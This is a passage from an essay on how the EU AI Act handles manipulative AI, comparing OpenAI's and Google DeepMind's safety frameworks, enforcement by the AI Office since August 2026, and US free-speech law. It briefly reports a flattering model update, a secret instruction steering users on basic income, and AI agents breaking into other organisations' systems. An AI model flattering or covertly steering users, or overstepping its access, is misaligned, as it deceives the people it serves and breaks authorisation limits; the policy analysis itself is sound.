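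But this is a duty to manage a risk, so a provider that tests its model properly and takes sensible precautions may comply even if a campaign later uses the model to mislead voters. The duty also depends on how capable a model is in general, which is a poor guide to how persuasive it is. In their 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a model's persuasiveness depended more on training and instructions than on its size. A political consultancy could train a small open model to persuade without coming under the duty, though the consultancy would still be subject to the ban.

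Companies had written their own rules before the EU's came into force, and they disagreed about persuasion. From 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion under its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company tests for severe risks. It dropped persuasion from the version of 15 April 2025, saying it would instead handle the problem through measures such as forbidding customers to use its models for political campaigning and investigating influence operations. Nine days later it began to release the flattering update. The old framework probably would not have caught the flattery, because it covered how well a model could change people's minds, not how readily it agreed with them.

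Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. It set a threshold for models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and so cause severe harm at scale. The tests by Akbulut and colleagues serve this framework.

OpenAI treats manipulation mainly as something customers do and looks for offenders after release, while Google DeepMind tests the model before release. Testing beforehand protects better against influence that nobody intended, because in those cases there is no misuser to catch. However, Google DeepMind's threshold is high, and steady low-level flattery might never reach it. Either company can also rewrite its own framework at any time, but neither can rewrite the EU's duty. OpenAI signed the code in 2025, so it has to assess harmful manipulation in Europe even if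 its own framework leaves it out.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on model providers became enforceable on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Its AI Office is responsible for this work. According to McNeil, the office was hiring 38 more people and had opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

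Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the office has sent requests for information about security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. These are its first known inquiries, and they do not concern manipulation. According to a Euronews report that she cites, the office sent them to OpenAI and Anthropic after the companies' AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems.

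National authorities were originally in charge of enforcing the ban on manipulation, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has moved some cases to the EU's AI Office. CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* says the office now supervises systems developed by the same corporate group as their underlying model, as well as AI that is part of a very large online platform. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* dates this change to 2 August 2026. A complaint about ChatGPT or about Grok on X would therefore go to the AI Office, while a complaint about a campaign's texting service would normally go to a national authority if the service used another company's model.

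The AI Office is still working out its enforcement procedures. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) commented on a draft on 19 November. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, reports that the draft would give the office five years to impose a fine. Each of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a total of ten years. A long limit suits manipulation cases, because the manipulation may be discovered only when an employee leaves or a researcher gets access to old conversations.

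Some national authorities have begun to enforce the Act's prohibitions. In September, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) announced that Denmark had completed its first inspections for prohibited practices, which covered telemarketing among other industries. PPC Land's *Italy warns AI startup Slack stress-detection plug-in may violate two EU laws* (2026) describes a formal warning about emotion recognition at work, issued to a company whose software inferred employees' stress from their messages. As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have publicly brought a manipulation case under Article 5(1)(a).

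The ban's many elements probably explain part of this. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) describes a simpler ban, which since 2 December has prohibited AI systems from generating realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A regulator has to show that there is such an image, that the person in it is identifiable and that they did not consent. It does not have to show that anybody made a different decision or suffered significant harm, so I expect cases under that rule first.

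### Free speech and the contrast with American law

The main objection to banning manipulative AI is that somebody in government has to decide which influence is manipulative. Officials may readily believe that their opponents' supporters lack the ability to make an informed decision. A provider facing a fine of 7 per cent of its turnover might also stop its chatbot from discussing immigration or abortion, which would deprive people of arguments they wanted to hear.

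The ban's wording limits this danger because it applies to techniques rather than opinions. The European Commission says that the ban does not cover lawful persuasion, including appeals to emotion that respect people's ability to judge for themselves. Under Recital 29 of the Act, ordinary lawful advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation. But a regulator cannot always judge a technique without judging content, because it has to decide what is true before it can call a message misleading.

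The requirement of significant harm is the ban's strongest safeguard, but it also leaves small effects on elections outside the ban. If lawmakers removed it to cover a misleading message that shifted 10,000 votes, regulators would have grounds to investigate almost any close campaign that used AI. I think Europe is right to keep the requirement for political messages and to rely on disclosure and independent access to campaigns' records instead of a broader ban. The Danish reading is better for small financial losses, because adding up €4 payments doesn't require regulators to take sides in a political argument.

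American law gives speech much stronger protection. Under the First Amendment, the government can rarely punish political speech for its content, even if it is false. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military honours. Misleading commercial advertising gets no such protection, so American authorities can act much more easily against the operator of a chatbot that sells fake cures than against the operator of one that misleads voters. It is less clear whether a chatbot's replies are protected speech at all. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, declined to rule at that stage that they were.

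Texas lawmakers kept the intent condition in their state's AI law, which took effect in January 2026. Its section on manipulating human behaviour prohibits developing or deploying AI systems with the intent to encourage self-harm, violence or crime. Both the flattering update and the secret instruction about basic income would almost certainly be legal under that section.

The lead opinion in *Alvarez* argued that the remedy for false speech is true speech. This remedy works best when other people can hear the falsehood, as they could with a radio broadcast. Nobody else can answer what a chatbot tells a voter in private unless she shows it to them or the law gives someone a way to see it.
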